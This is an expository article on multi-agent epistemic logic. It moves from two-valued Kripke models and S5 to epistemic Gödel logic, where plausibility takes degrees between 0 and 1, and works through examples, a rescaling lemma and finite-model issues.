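# Degrees of plausibility in epistemic logic for several agents

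## How epistemic logic models several agents, and what two values leave out

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. Its formulas concern what an agent knows, including what one agent knows about another's knowledge. An agent can be a person, a player in a game, a robot or a process in a computer network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces the modern subject to work G. H. von Wright published in 1951 and to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Economists and computer scientists took up the subject later, largely because bargaining and communication require several parties to reason about each other's information.

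In standard epistemic logic, every statement about knowledge is either true or false. Ann knows that it is raining or she does not, and she considers hail possible or she does not. Everyday judgements of plausibility are finer, since someone who can rule out neither rain nor hail may still find hail much less plausible. Several logics therefore add degrees, from completely implausible (the agent knows that the statement is false) to entirely plausible. These logics differ over what a degree is and how it behaves, but they all start from the two-valued model of knowledge.

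### Worlds and cells

The model starts from the old idea that things might be other than they are, and that an agent with limited information cannot tell which possibility is the actual one. Logicians call each complete way things might be a world, or a state. An agent knows a statement if it is true in every world that the agent's information leaves open. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of someone who walks through a sunny San Francisco with no news of the weather in London. This person knows that it is sunny in San Francisco, because it is sunny there in every world open to them. They don't know whether it is sunny in London, because it is sunny there in some of those worlds and raining in others. An agent comes to know more as worlds are ruled out, as the rainy ones would be here by a reliable report of sunshine in London.

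The formal version is a Kripke model, named after the philosopher Saul Kripke. It consists of

- a non-empty set of worlds;
- for each agent a, a relation R_a between worlds, which links w to v if a considers v possible when w is the actual world;
- a valuation, which fixes the basic statements that are true in each world.

For knowledge, R_a usually relates two worlds if they are indistinguishable to agent a, meaning that the agent has the same information in both. This relation is reflexive (every world is indistinguishable from itself), symmetric (if w is indistinguishable from v, then v is indistinguishable from w) and transitive (if w is indistinguishable from v, and v from u, then w is indistinguishable from u). It is therefore an equivalence relation, and it divides the worlds into groups called the agent's cells, with each world in exactly one cell. Each agent has a separate set of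 cells over the same worlds. As Fagin and colleagues remark, the word "indistinguishable" is a little loose, since the agent understands that the worlds differ but lacks the information to settle which one is actual.

Truth is always truth at a world. The valuation settles the basic statements. "Not φ" (¬φ) is true at a world exactly when φ is not, and "φ and ψ" (φ ∧ ψ) is true when both parts are. Two further clauses bring in the agents:

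- □_a φ, "a knows φ", is true at w if φ is true in every world of a's cell at w;
- ◇_a φ, "φ is plausible for a", is true at w if φ is true in at least one world of that cell.

Many textbooks write K_a for □_a. The operators □_a and ◇_a can each be defined from the other, because ◇_a φ is equivalent to ¬□_a ¬φ. A statement is therefore plausible for an agent exactly when the agent does not know it to be false. Bílková, Ferguson and Kozhemiachenko (2025) also read ◇_a this way in *Tableaux for epistemic Gödel logic*. This sense of "plausible" is very weak, because a statement that holds in only one far-fetched world of the cell counts as just as plausible as one that holds in all of them.

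### Ann, Ben and the weather

The running example has three worlds (dry, rain and hail) that differ only in the weather, and rain is the actual one. Ann sits in a room without windows and cannot tell any of the worlds apart. Ben sits under a tin roof and can hear whether something is falling, but he cannot tell rain from hail.

| World | Ann's cell | Ben's cell | Ann considers hail possible | Ben knows it is dry |
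|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | {dry, rain, hail} | {dry} | true | true |
| rain (actual) | {dry, rain, hail} | {rain, hail} | true | false |
| hail | {dry, rain, hail} | {rain, hail} | true | false |

"Ann considers hail possible", or ◇_Ann hail, is true at the rain world because Ann's cell there contains the hail world. "Ben knows that it is not dry", or □_Ben ¬dry, is also true there, because Ben's cell is {rain, hail} and it is not dry in either world.

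"Ann does not know whether Ben knows that it is dry" is more complex because it describes one agent's knowledge of another's knowledge. An agent does not know whether φ when she considers both φ and ¬φ possible, so the formula is ◇_Ann □_Ben dry ∧ ◇_Ann ¬□_Ben dry. We evaluate nested formulas from the inside out. The last column of the table shows that □_Ben dry is true at the dry world and false at the rain and hail worlds. Ann's cell contains worlds of both kinds, so both halves of the formula are true at the rain world, and Ann does not know there whether Ben knows that it is dry.

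Ann does know something about Ben, though. In each of the three worlds Ben knows whether it is dry, so Ann knows that he knows whether it is dry, even though she could not say which answer he would give. Statements about knowledge can be nested to any depth. Fagin and colleagues take an example from the Watergate affair: Dean does not know whether Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows of the burglary. Most people find this hard to follow in English, but in symbols it has the same form as Ann's case, ◇_Dean φ ∧ ◇_Dean ¬φ, where φ stands for □_Nixon □_Dean □_Nixon burglary.

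Nesting also explains why the model has to contain worlds that an agent has ruled out. At the rain world, Ben knows that it is not dry. But if the model left out the dry world, Ann would know this too, and Ben could no longer know that she doesn't. Sometimes a model even needs two worlds with the same weather. If Ben cannot tell whether a friend has phoned Ann to say that it is raining, the model needs one rain world in which Ann knows about the rain and another in which she does not. A world therefore includes what the agents know as well as facts such as the weather.

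### Validity, knowledge and belief

A formula is valid for a class of models if it is true at every world of every model in the class. The valid formulas are the general laws of the class, and we can use them to check whether □_a can properly be called knowledge.

Where every relation is an equivalence relation, the resulting logic has the name S5. Its main laws, in which → means "if … then", are these:

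- □_a(φ → ψ) → (□_a φ → □_a ψ): agents draw the consequences of what they know;
- □_a φ → φ: what an agent knows is true;
- □_a φ → □_a □_a φ: agents know what they know (positive introspection);
- ¬□_a φ → □_a ¬□_a φ: agents know what they do not know (negative introspection).

There is also a rule that if φ is valid, so is □_a φ. The law that whatever an agent knows is true follows from reflexivity, since the actual world always lies in the agent's cell at that world. The introspection laws hold because the agent has the same cell at every world in it, so a statement about what the agent knows has the same truth value throughout the cell.

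These laws describe an idealised reasoner. The rule and the law about consequences hold in every Kripke model, and together they make agents logically omniscient, meaning that agents know every logical truth and everything that follows from what they know. Philosophers also dispute introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hintikka accepted the positive law for knowledge and rejected the negative one, while Timothy Williamson has argued that the positive law fails because observation is slightly inexact. S5 is still common in computer science and game theory, where it is often reasonable to treat what agents know as what follows from their information.

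Belief differs from knowledge mainly because it can be false. The usual logic for belief, KD45, keeps both introspection laws but replaces the law of truth with a weaker one, that an agent never believes a contradiction. In the model, the belief relation must be serial (it links each world to at least one world), transitive, and Euclidean (if it links w to both v and u, it links v to u). It need not link a world to itself. Suppose the noise on the roof persuades Ben that it is hailing. His belief relation then links both the rain world and the hail world only to the hail world. At the rain world, he wrongly believes that it is hailing. He does not know that it is hailing, because the rain world is still in his cell.

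Combining the two logics has an awkward consequence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to a 1993 result by Voorbraak. If Ben does not know that it is hailing, then by negative introspection he knows that he does not know it. If people believe whatever they know, he also believes that he does not know it, and since his beliefs are consistent, he cannot believe that he knows it. So Ben is never mistaken about whether he knows something, even when he is mistaken about the weather. This is rather odd if his belief is a firm conviction, though tolerable if it is a hunch.

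### Why the model cannot rank hail below rain

Suppose Ann, still in her windowless room, finds hail less plausible than rain. Bílková and colleagues use the same comparison to illustrate that people ordinarily compare plausibilities but seldom put numbers on them. The weather model doesn't represent Ann's view. A second Ann, who finds rain and hail equally plausible, can rule out no more than the first, so her cell is also {dry, rain, hail}. Ben's cells don't change. Both Anns therefore get the same model, and the same formulas are true of both.

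A symmetry argument shows that no formula made up only of statements about what Ann does and does not know, however nested, can express that she finds hail less plausible than rain. Swapping the rain world and the hail world leaves Ann's single cell and Ben's two cells unchanged. So if a formula is true at the rain world, exchanging the words "rain" and "hail" in it gives a formula that is true at the hail world. Now suppose that a formula of this kind meant "Ann finds hail less plausible than rain" and were true at the rain world. Exchanging the words would give a formula meaning "Ann finds rain less plausible than hail", which would be true at the hail world. But statements about what Ann knows have the same truth value throughout her cell, which includes the rain world, so this second formula would be true there too. Ann would then find each kind of weather less plausible than the other,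 which is impossible.

Adding extra copies of the rain world, so that rain outnumbers hail, does not help either. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives the general theorem behind this, which concerns bisimulations, or ways of matching the worlds of two models. Matched worlds must agree on the basic statements, and any world an agent considers possible from one must match a world that the same agent considers possible from the other. By the theorem, matched worlds satisfy exactly the same formulas. Ten identical rain worlds all match the single original, so formulas built with □ and ◇ cannot distinguish ten rain worlds from one. Graded modal logics have operators that do count, such as "φ is true in at least n accessible worlds". But the degree then depends on how many worlds the modeller chose to include, and it is not obvious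 why that number should reflect anyone's opinion about hail.

A belief relation can rank worlds by plausibility, but only on two levels. If Ann believes that it is not hailing but does not know it, worlds with hail lie outside her set of believed worlds, while worlds with rain can lie inside it. If she thinks dry weather most plausible, rain less so and hail least, a single set of believed worlds has to put two of the three on the same level.

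Two values also leave no room for vagueness, which is different from uncertainty. "Paul is tall" is vague because "tall" has no sharp boundary, so somebody who knows Paul's height to the millimetre may still hesitate to call the statement simply true or false. Fuzzy logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* describes it, handles such statements with degrees of truth, typically numbers from 0 to 1. In the weather case, "It is hailing" is wholly true or wholly false in each world, but Ann does not know which world she is in. This fits the definition Dubois (2011) gives in *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States*, where an agent is uncertain about a proposition if the agent does not know its truth value. Ann could end her uncertainty by looking out of a window, but measuring Paul again would not make "tall" any less vague. The two can occur together,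 as when Ann has never met Paul and wonders whether he is tall. *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* attributes a long-running controversy in artificial intelligence to the confusion of degrees of belief with degrees of truth.

Three approaches add degrees to the model of worlds and cells. Epistemic Gödel logic, a fuzzy logic of knowledge, gives every statement a value between 0 and 1, and the value of ◇_a φ is the degree to which a finds φ plausible. Plausibility models keep statements true or false and rank the worlds inside each cell, with or without numbers. *Bisimulation and expressivity for conditional belief, degrees of belief, and safe belief* (Andersen, Bolander and colleagues, 2016) describes such a model as an ordinary S5 model for several agents plus an ordering of the worlds each agent considers possible. Probabilistic logics and their generalisations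 assign degrees to sets of worlds, so Ann might give {hail} a probability of 0.1 and {rain, hail} a probability of 0.4.

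## Plausibility as a truth value between 0 and 1: epistemic Gödel logic

In epistemic Gödel logic, every statement has a truth value from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true). The truth value of "φ is plausible for a" is how plausible a finds φ. Bílková and colleagues developed the version for several agents, S5G^c_inv. It combines the laws of S5, the truth values of Gödel logic (G), crisp (c) accessibility (each world is either accessible to an agent or not) and an involutive (inv) negation, which turns a value x into 1 − x.

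The best argument for such a logic is that people usually compare plausibilities without putting numbers on them, as Ann does with rain and hail. *Modal logic for reasoning about uncertainty and confusion* (Bílková, Ferguson and Kozhemiachenko, 2025) gives the example of someone who thinks a wallet is more likely to be in the drawer than in the bag. Gödel logic suits such comparisons because the truth of a formula depends only on the order of the values in it.

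But this argument supports any logic of comparison, including logics in which statements are only true or false. One of these adds an operator ⪰ to two-valued logic, where φ ⪰ ψ means that φ is at least as likely as ψ. The case for fuzzy truth values specifically rests on statements that are vague as well as uncertain. For example, nobody should find it more plausible that Paula is very tall than that she is quite tall. "Very tall" and "quite tall" are degrees of one property, and as Bílková and colleagues point out, this connection is hard to express if "Paula is tall" can only be true or false.

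### Language and truth values

Formulas start from basic statements such as "Paul is tall" and combine them with ~ (not), ∧ (and), → (if … then) and an operator □_a for each agent a. A model consists of a set of worlds, a division of the worlds into cells for each agent, and a valuation v that gives every basic statement a number from 0 to 1 at every world. The values of longer formulas follow from these clauses, where v(φ, w) is the value of φ at world w:

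- v(~φ, w) = 1 − v(φ, w);
- v(φ ∧ ψ, w) is the lower of v(φ, w) and v(ψ, w);
- v(φ → ψ, w) is 1 if v(φ, w) ≤ v(ψ, w), and v(ψ, w) otherwise;
- v(□_a φ, w) is the infimum of the values of φ in a's cell at w;
- v(◇_a φ, w) is the supremum of the values of φ in a's cell at w.

The infimum of a set of values is the greatest number that none of them falls below, and the supremum is the least number that none of them exceeds. In a cell with finitely many worlds, they are the lowest and highest values. In an infinite cell, the values may get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it, and the supremum is then 1. This is why some invalid formulas fail only in infinite models.

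The weather case shows how the last two clauses work. Let "the weather is rough" have the value 0 at the dry world, 0.4 at the rain world and 0.9 at the hail world, and suppose it is raining. Ann cannot tell the three worlds apart, so □_Ann rough has the value 0 and ◇_Ann rough has the value 0.9. Ben can rule out the dry world, so □_Ben rough has the value 0.4 and ◇_Ben rough has the value 0.9. Ben therefore knows to degree 0.4 that the weather is rough, because it is at least that rough in every world he cannot rule out. In general, □ and ◇ give the lowest and highest truth degrees that an agent's information allows.

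The clause for →, known as Gödel implication, makes it possible to express comparisons. The formula φ → ψ has the value 1 exactly when φ is at most as true as ψ, so ◇_a φ → ◇_a ψ has the value 1 exactly when a finds φ at most as plausible as ψ. The statements compared have to be matters of degree themselves. "It is hailing" is wholly true or wholly false in each weather world, so ◇_Ann hail can only be 0 or 1 in this logic. When φ is truer than ψ, the implication has the value of ψ, however small the gap. This follows from the natural requirement that the implication be as true as possible without making its conjunction with φ truer than ψ. The value of φ → ψ is therefore the greatest number z for which the lower of z and v(φ, w) does not exceed v(ψ, w).

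A formula is valid if it has the value 1 at every world of every model. The laws of S5 still hold. □_a φ → φ is valid because w belongs to a's cell at w, so the infimum over the cell cannot exceed the value of φ at w. □_a φ also has the same value at every world in a cell, so introspection holds in a graded form. If Ben knows to degree 0.4 that the weather is rough, he knows to degree 0.4 that he knows it. The formula □_a ◇_a φ always has the same value as ◇_a φ, so agents are never in doubt about how plausible they find something, which is as strong an idealisation as it was in the two-valued logic.

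Several further connectives are abbreviations:

- φ ∨ ψ ("φ or ψ") stands for ~(~φ ∧ ~ψ) and has the higher of the two values;
- φ ↔ ψ stands for (φ → ψ) ∧ (ψ → φ). It has the value 1 if φ and ψ have equal values, and otherwise the lower of the two;
- ¬φ, the Gödel negation, stands for φ → 0, where 0 is a formula that is wholly false everywhere. It has the value 1 if φ has the value 0, and it has the value 0 in every other case;
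- △φ ("φ is wholly true") has the value 1 if φ has the value 1, and 0 otherwise.

*Degree-preserving Gödel logics with an involution* (Coniglio, Esteva and colleagues, 2021) defines △φ as ¬~φ. The operator turns a graded comparison into a yes or no, since △(φ → ψ) has the value 1 if φ is at most as true as ψ and 0 otherwise. We can then express that agent a finds φ strictly less plausible than ψ with the formula ~△(◇_a ψ → ◇_a φ), which denies the reverse comparison.

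### What 0 means, and which negation is "not"

A statement has plausibility 0 for an agent exactly when the agent knows it to be false, which is also what "implausible" means in the two-valued case. If ◇_a p has the value 0, the supremum of p over a's cell is 0, so p is wholly false in every world of the cell. Then ~p is wholly true in all of them, and □_a ~p has the value 1. The same steps in reverse prove the converse. More generally, ◇_a p has the value 1 minus the value of □_a ~p, so a statement becomes less plausible for an agent as the agent comes closer to knowing its negation.

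The value 1 is much easier to reach, since ◇_a p has it whenever p is wholly true in at least one world of the cell. If p is wholly true in one world and wholly false in another, both p and ~p are entirely plausible for a. "Entirely plausible" here means something like "for all a knows, wholly true", which is weaker than its ordinary English meaning. Someone who finds it entirely plausible that Paul is tall need not be inclined to believe it.

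The logic has two negations, which agree on the values 0 and 1 and on nothing in between.

| Value of φ | ~φ | ¬φ | △φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose p, "Paula is tall", has the value ½. It seems reasonable that "Paula is not tall" also has the value ½, and that its value rises above ½ if Paula is shorter than average. The negation ~ behaves this way. With ¬, "Paula is not tall" would be completely false if Paula were even slightly tall. Bílková and colleagues conclude that ¬ translates "not" poorly here, because ¬p amounts to claiming that p is contradictory.

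The negation in Gödel logic comes from intuitionistic logic, which Gödel logic extends with one law, (φ → ψ) ∨ (ψ → φ). In intuitionistic logic, ¬φ means that φ leads to an absurdity, which is written φ → 0, and ¬¬φ does not imply φ. This meaning makes sense in mathematics but is strange for "not tall". The negation is still useful in the epistemic logic, since ¬¬φ has the value 1 whenever φ is true to any positive degree.

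With ~, we can define ◇_a p as ~□_a ~p, but only if accessibility is crisp. Suppose p has the value 0.3 in every world of a's cell. Then ◇_a p is 0.3, and so is ~□_a ~p, because ~p is 0.7 throughout and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. But ¬□_a ¬p is 1, because ¬p is 0 throughout. Caicedo and Rodríguez (2011), in *Bi-modal Gödel logic over [0,1]-valued Kripke frames*, showed that without ~, neither □ nor ◇ can be defined from the other in Gödel modal logic, which is why the older systems treat them as separate operators.

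With ~, contradictions are no longer always wholly false. If p has the value ½, so does p ∧ ~p, and (p ∧ ~p) → q is not valid. Bílková and colleagues count this as an advantage in their work on uncertainty and confusion. In two-valued logic all contradictions are equivalent, so a person who believes one believes them all, whereas real people may accept one contradiction and reject another, or reject one more firmly than another. However, p ∨ ~p can also have the value ½, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks that "Paula is tall or Paula is not tall" is plainly true.

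### Alice, Brittney and Paul

Bílková and colleagues show how far the graded logic departs from the two-valued one with a formula about two agents, Alice (a) and Brittney (b), and a third person, Paul. Let p be "Paul is tall". The formula is

(□_a(~p → p) ∧ ◇_a p) → ◇_b p.

By the clause for implication, the part ~p → p has the value 1 when 1 − v(p, w) ≤ v(p, w), that is, when the value of p is at least ½. Otherwise it has the same value as p. We can read it as "Paul is quite tall" and reserve "very tall" for worlds in which p has the value 1. The whole formula then means that whenever Alice knows that Paul is quite tall, "Paul is tall" is at least as plausible for Brittney as for Alice.

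This formula is valid in two-valued logic, where ~p → p is equivalent to p. Its first part then means that Alice knows that Paul is tall. Since Alice knows p, p is true in the actual world. That world is in Brittney's cell, so p is plausible for Brittney too.

In the graded logic, a model with three worlds refutes it. The proposition p has the value ½ at the actual world w0 and at w1, and the value 1 at w2. Alice cannot tell w0 from w2, and Brittney cannot tell w0 from w1.

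| World | Value of p | Alice's cell | Brittney's cell | ◇_a p | ◇_b p | The formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | ½ | {w1} | {w0, w1} | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| w0 (actual) | ½ | {w0, w2} | {w0, w1} | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| w2 | 1 | {w0, w2} | {w2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Alice's cell at w0 consists of w0 and w2. The value of ~p → p is ½ → ½ = 1 at w0 and 0 → 1 = 1 at w2, so □_a(~p → p) = 1. The highest value of p in her cell is 1, at w2, so ◇_a p = 1. The antecedent of the formula takes the lower of these two values, which is 1. Brittney's cell contains only worlds where p is ½, so ◇_b p = ½. Since 1 is greater than ½, the implication takes the value of its consequent, and the formula has the value ½ at w0.

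In everyday terms, Paul is somewhat tall. For all Alice knows, he might be very tall, but Brittney's information rules that out. This situation is ordinary, yet no two-valued model can represent it, because it depends on the difference between being tall to degree ½ and being tall to degree 1.

The formula fails because Brittney does find it plausible that Paul is tall, but only to degree ½, and the formula requires her degree to be as high as Alice's. It becomes valid if we replace ◇_b p with ¬¬◇_b p, which requires only that Brittney not know p to be false. If ◇_b p is 0, then p is 0 in the actual world, so ~p → p is 0 there too, and so is □_a(~p → p). The two-valued law therefore still holds for what agents can rule out, though not for their degrees of plausibility.

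Bílková and colleagues weaken the formula less drastically:

(□_a(~p → p) ∧ ◇_a p) → (~◇_b p → ◇_b p).

The new ending means that Brittney's degree of plausibility for p is at least ½. To see that this formula is valid, take any world w in any model and let c be the value of ◇_b p there. If c is at least ½, the ending has the value 1, and so does the whole formula. If c is below ½, the ending has the value c, so we must show that the "if" part is at most c. Since w is in Brittney's cell at w, the value of p at w is at most c. This is below ½, so ~p → p has the same value as p there. Since w is also in Alice's cell, □_a(~p → p) cannot exceed that value, so the "if" part is at most c.

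This proof relies on Alice's knowledge that Paul is at least ½ tall and does not use ◇_a p, which says that she finds it plausible that he is tall. Her knowledge guarantees that Paul is at least ½ tall in the actual world, which Brittney cannot rule out. The two agents' cells need to share only the actual world. The comparison assumes that ½ means the same for Alice as for Brittney.

Nested formulas work as they did for Ann and Ben, from the inside out. At w0, ◇_b p has the value ½, and at w2 it has the value 1, because Brittney's cell at w2 contains only w2. Alice cannot tell these worlds apart. Therefore at w0

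- □_a ◇_b p = ½, the lower of the two values;
- ◇_a ◇_b p = 1, the higher of the two.

Alice knows only to degree ½ that Brittney finds it plausible that Paul is tall. Alice also finds it entirely plausible that Brittney finds this entirely plausible, although in fact Brittney does not.

Paul is equally tall at w0 and w1, but Alice's information differs between them. At w1 she has ruled out that Paul is very tall, so ◇_a p is ½ there and 1 at w0. Brittney cannot tell the two worlds apart, so at w0 □_b ◇_a p is ½ and ◇_b ◇_a p is 1. If we deleted w1, Brittney would know that Alice finds it entirely plausible that Paul is tall.

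### Very heavy and quite heavy

A second example concerns a single agent, Ann, and a suitcase. Let s be "the suitcase is very heavy". Bílková and colleagues render "the suitcase is quite heavy" as ~s → s, the same construction as for Paul. Ann should find "very heavy" at most as plausible as "quite heavy".

The value of ~s → s is 1 where s is at least ½ and equals the value of s elsewhere, so it is never lower than the value of s. Its supremum over Ann's cell is therefore never lower than the supremum of s, and ◇_a s → ◇_a(~s → s) is valid. The converse, ◇_a(~s → s) → ◇_a s, is not valid. If s has the value ½ in every world of Ann's cell, then ◇_a(~s → s) is 1 and ◇_a s is ½, so the converse has the value ½. In two-valued logic, s and ~s → s are equivalent, so Ann would have to find them equally plausible.

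This adds expressive power, and it supports the argument that comparisons of plausibility sometimes depend on degrees of truth. However, the rendering of "quite heavy" is rougher than the example suggests. The suitcase is quite heavy to degree 0.49 if s has the value 0.49, but to degree 1 if s has the value 0.5. A few grams can make that difference, even though the reason for using degrees of truth was that words like "heavy" have no such sharp boundary. The jump affects the exact values but not the ordering of "very" and "quite".

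### What the numbers mean

If people compare plausibilities without assigning numbers, a logic full of numbers needs some defence. The defence is a lemma showing that most of the numerical detail makes no difference. Take a function g that assigns a new value to every value from 0 to 1, and suppose that

- g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1;
- g preserves order, so that x ≤ y exactly when g(x) ≤ g(y);
- g respects the involution, so that g(1 − x) = 1 − g(x).

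Suppose we apply g to the value of every basic statement at every world and leave the worlds and cells unchanged. By the lemma, any formula φ that had the value x at a world now has the value g(x) there. The lemma holds as stated when cells are finite. When cells are infinite, either g must also have no jumps or the models must be of the modified kind for which Bílková and colleagues state the lemma.

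The proof is by induction on formulas. Suppose the lemma holds for φ and ψ, and let x be the original value of φ. Then the new value of ~φ is 1 − g(x), which equals g(1 − x) by the third condition. Because g preserves order, it preserves the minimum in ∧ and the infimum in □_a. The value of φ → ψ is 1 if the value of φ is at most that of ψ, and otherwise it is the value of ψ. Applying g doesn't change which case holds, and g(1) = 1, so the lemma also holds for φ → ψ.

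One function that meets the conditions is g(x) = 3x² − 2x³. It sends 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.104, 0.352 and 0.648. The original values are evenly spaced and the second is twice the first. The new values have neither property, but every comparison between them has the same result as before. Therefore, neither "Ann finds φ twice as plausible as ψ" nor the size of the gap between two degrees has any meaning in this logic.

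The midpoint does have a meaning, because the third condition gives g(½) = 1 − g(½), so g(½) = ½ for every permitted g. Each permitted g also fixes 0 and 1. It can move the other values, provided it preserves their order and any two values that sum to 1 still do so afterwards. The logic can therefore also express which of two values is nearer to ½. Bílková and colleagues explain why the condition on 1 − x is necessary. Suppose a function moved ½ to ⅔. The formula p ↔ ~p has the value 1 when p has the value ½, but it has the value ⅓ when p has the value ⅔, because ~p then has the value ⅓.

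Without ~, the midpoint has no special status, because the properties of Gödel logics depend only on the order of the truth values. *Skolemization and Decidability of the Bernays-Schoenfinkel Class in Goedel Logics* (2025) also notes this for the versions with quantifiers. Even with ~, the number ½ is partly a convention. Coniglio and colleagues let ~ stand for any operation that reverses the order of the values and gives back the original value when applied twice. In the present logic that operation is 1 − x, and ½ is the value that equals its own negation.

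The lemma is a good answer to the worry about numbers, since a modeller who writes 0.4 and 0.9 has committed the agent to little more than an order. But the order is itself a substantial commitment. Any two numbers between 0 and 1 are comparable, so the formula (◇_a φ → ◇_a ψ) ∨ (◇_a ψ → ◇_a φ) is valid, whatever φ and ψ are about. Someone may think hail less plausible than rain but have no view on whether hail is more or less plausible than a post office strike. The logic cannot represent such a person. The fact that people compare plausibility without numbers is therefore a good argument for using order alone, but a weaker one for using an order in which everything is comparable.

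### "Rather than" and confusion

A fixed midpoint makes it possible to compare a statement with its own negation. "I think that my wallet is in the drawer rather than elsewhere" does not compare the drawer with any particular other place. It means that the degree to which the speaker thinks the wallet is in the drawer is greater than ½. With d for "my wallet is in the drawer" and □ for "I think that", Bílková and colleagues formalise the sentence as

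~△(□d → ~□d).

The inner implication has the value 1 exactly when the value of □d is at most 1 minus itself, that is, at most ½. The operator △ keeps the value 1 and turns any lower value into 0, and the outer ~ swaps 0 and 1. So the whole formula has the value 1 if □d is greater than ½ and 0 otherwise.

No formula without ~ can do this, even if △ is available. Without ~, a rescaling need only preserve 0, 1 and the order of the values, so it can move 0.6 to 0.4. A formula without ~ that is wholly true at 0.6 is therefore wholly true at 0.4 as well. *Simple tableaux for two expansions of Gödel modal logic* (Bílková, Ferguson and Kozhemiachenko, 2024), which introduced the wallet example, proves a similar result about sources of information that trust one another to various degrees. The statement that every source trusts some source to a degree above ½ can be expressed with ~ but not without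 it.

The value ½ itself represents what the authors call confusion. Ann wants to go to Brittney's birthday party. She knows only that it is this weekend and lasts one evening, so she cannot tell whether it is on Saturday (s) or on Sunday (~s). They write this as

□△(s ↔ ~s).

The part s ↔ ~s is wholly true only where s has the value ½, because only then do s and ~s have the same value. The whole formula has the value 1 if s has the value ½ in every world open to Ann, and 0 otherwise.

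The formula for "rather than" convincingly captures what the phrase means, but the formula for confusion is less convincing. An ordinary epistemic model of Ann's situation would contain one world with the party on Saturday and another with it on Sunday. In that model s is 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so the confusion formula has the value 0, although Ann doesn't know which day the party is on. The formula can also be true of somebody who isn't confused. In the model for Paul, p has the value ½ in both worlds of Brittney's cell, so □_b△(p ↔ ~p) has the value 1 at w0. But Brittney knows that Paul is a borderline case, and so knows exactly how tall he is on the scale the model uses.

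### From one agent to several

Melvin Fitting proposed Kripke models with many truth values and gave a complete set of axioms for the case of finitely many values, using a language with a name for each value. Caicedo and Rodríguez used all the numbers between 0 and 1 as truth values and allowed accessibility to be graded as well. They started from sentences that combine vagueness with possibility, such as "John is possibly tall". They announced their results in 2004 and published them in full in *A Godel Modal Logic* (Caicedo and Rodríguez, 2009). They found complete axioms for formulas that use only □ and for formulas that use only ◇. Requiring accessibility to be crisp changes which ◇-formulas are valid but not which □-formulas are.

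Axioms for the full logic with both operators came later, in their 2011 paper, which also gave axioms for the Gödel counterpart of S5. *Towards a Proof Theory of Gödel Modal Logics* (Metcalfe and Olivetti, 2011) developed systems for proving formulas step by step. *Epistemic Extension of Gödel Logic* (Dastgheib, Sharafi and colleagues, 2016) gave a logic of belief with fuzzy statements and graded accessibility. *Simplified Kripke semantics for K45-like Godel modal logics and its axiomatic extensions* (2021) showed that an algorithm can test validity in the Gödel counterparts of K45 and KD45, two standard logics of belief.

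When Bílková and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no such test for an epistemic Gödel logic with more than one agent, and they set out to provide one. They also knew of no complete set of axioms for any Gödel modal logic that includes ~. Work on the logics without ~ has continued with *A Gödel Modal Logic Over Witnessed Models* (Ferrari, Giardini and colleagues, 2026), which studies models in which every value of a □ or ◇ formula is one that some world attains. It gives a procedure that either establishes that a formula is valid in all such models or constructs a finite model in which it fails.

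## Infinitely many values, finite models and testing validity

A formula is not valid if its value falls below 1 in even one model. In two-valued S5, every formula that is not valid fails in some finite model, which is called the finite model property. Epistemic Gödel logic lacks this property under the value clauses given so far, so a computer could search through every finite model and still miss a counterexample that exists. Testing validity therefore requires a different kind of model or a different method, and Bílková and colleagues supply both.

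### A formula that fails only in infinite models

One example is the formula △◇_a p → ◇_a △p. It means if a finds p entirely plausible, a cannot rule out that p is wholly true. Since △ yields only the values 0 and 1, the formula fails exactly when ◇_a p is 1 and ◇_a △p is 0.

This cannot happen in a finite cell. If ◇_a p is 1, the highest value of p in the cell is 1, so p is 1 at some world in the cell. Then △p is also 1 at that world, so ◇_a △p is 1.

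Now suppose that a's cell contains infinitely many worlds w₁, w₂, …, and that p has the value 1 − 1/n at wₙ. The supremum of these values is 1, so ◇_a p is 1. But p is not wholly true at any of these worlds, so △p and ◇_a △p are 0 at all of them, and the formula has the value 0.

Such a cell can be realistic. Suppose that "Paul is tall" becomes steadily truer as height increases and is wholly true only at two metres and above. If Alice knows only that Paul is under two metres, she considers every height below two metres possible, and she finds it entirely plausible that he is tall, even though she knows that "Paul is tall" is not wholly true.

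Even without the involutive negation ~, a formula can hold in all finite models and fail in an infinite one. Ferrari and colleagues discuss the formula □¬¬q → ¬¬□q, which contains neither ~ nor △, and credit Caicedo and Rodríguez with showing that this happens. The formula ¬¬q has the value 1 whenever q has a positive value. If q has the value 1/n at each world wₙ of an infinite model, then ¬¬q is 1 at every world, and so is □¬¬q. But the infimum of the values of q is 0, so □q is 0 and ¬¬□q is also 0.

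### Models with a finite set of values for □ and ◇

In 2013 Caicedo, Metcalfe, Rodríguez and Rogger found a way round the problem for Gödel modal logics without ~. Bílková and colleagues adapt their idea. Worlds, cells and the values of basic statements stay as they were, but each agent a now has, at each world w, a finite set T_a(w) of numbers between 0 and 1. These sets meet three conditions:

- T_a(w) contains 0, ½ and 1;
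- if T_a(w) contains x, it also contains 1 − x;
- T_a(w) is the same at every world in a cell of agent a.

Only members of T_a(w) can be values of □_a φ and ◇_a φ at w, so the clauses for these formulas now involve rounding:

- v(□_a φ, w) is the greatest member of T_a(w) that does not exceed the infimum of the values of φ in a's cell;
- v(◇_a φ, w) is the least member of T_a(w) that is not below the supremum of those values.

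In the weather case, "the weather is rough" has the values 0.4 and 0.9 in Ben's cell at the rain world. If his value set is {0, ½, 1}, then □_Ben rough drops from 0.4 to 0 and ◇_Ben rough rises from 0.9 to 1. If the set is {0, 0.1, 0.4, ½, 0.6, 0.9, 1}, both formulas keep their values. Both □_a p → p and p → ◇_a p remain valid for any value set, because □ rounds down and ◇ rounds up.

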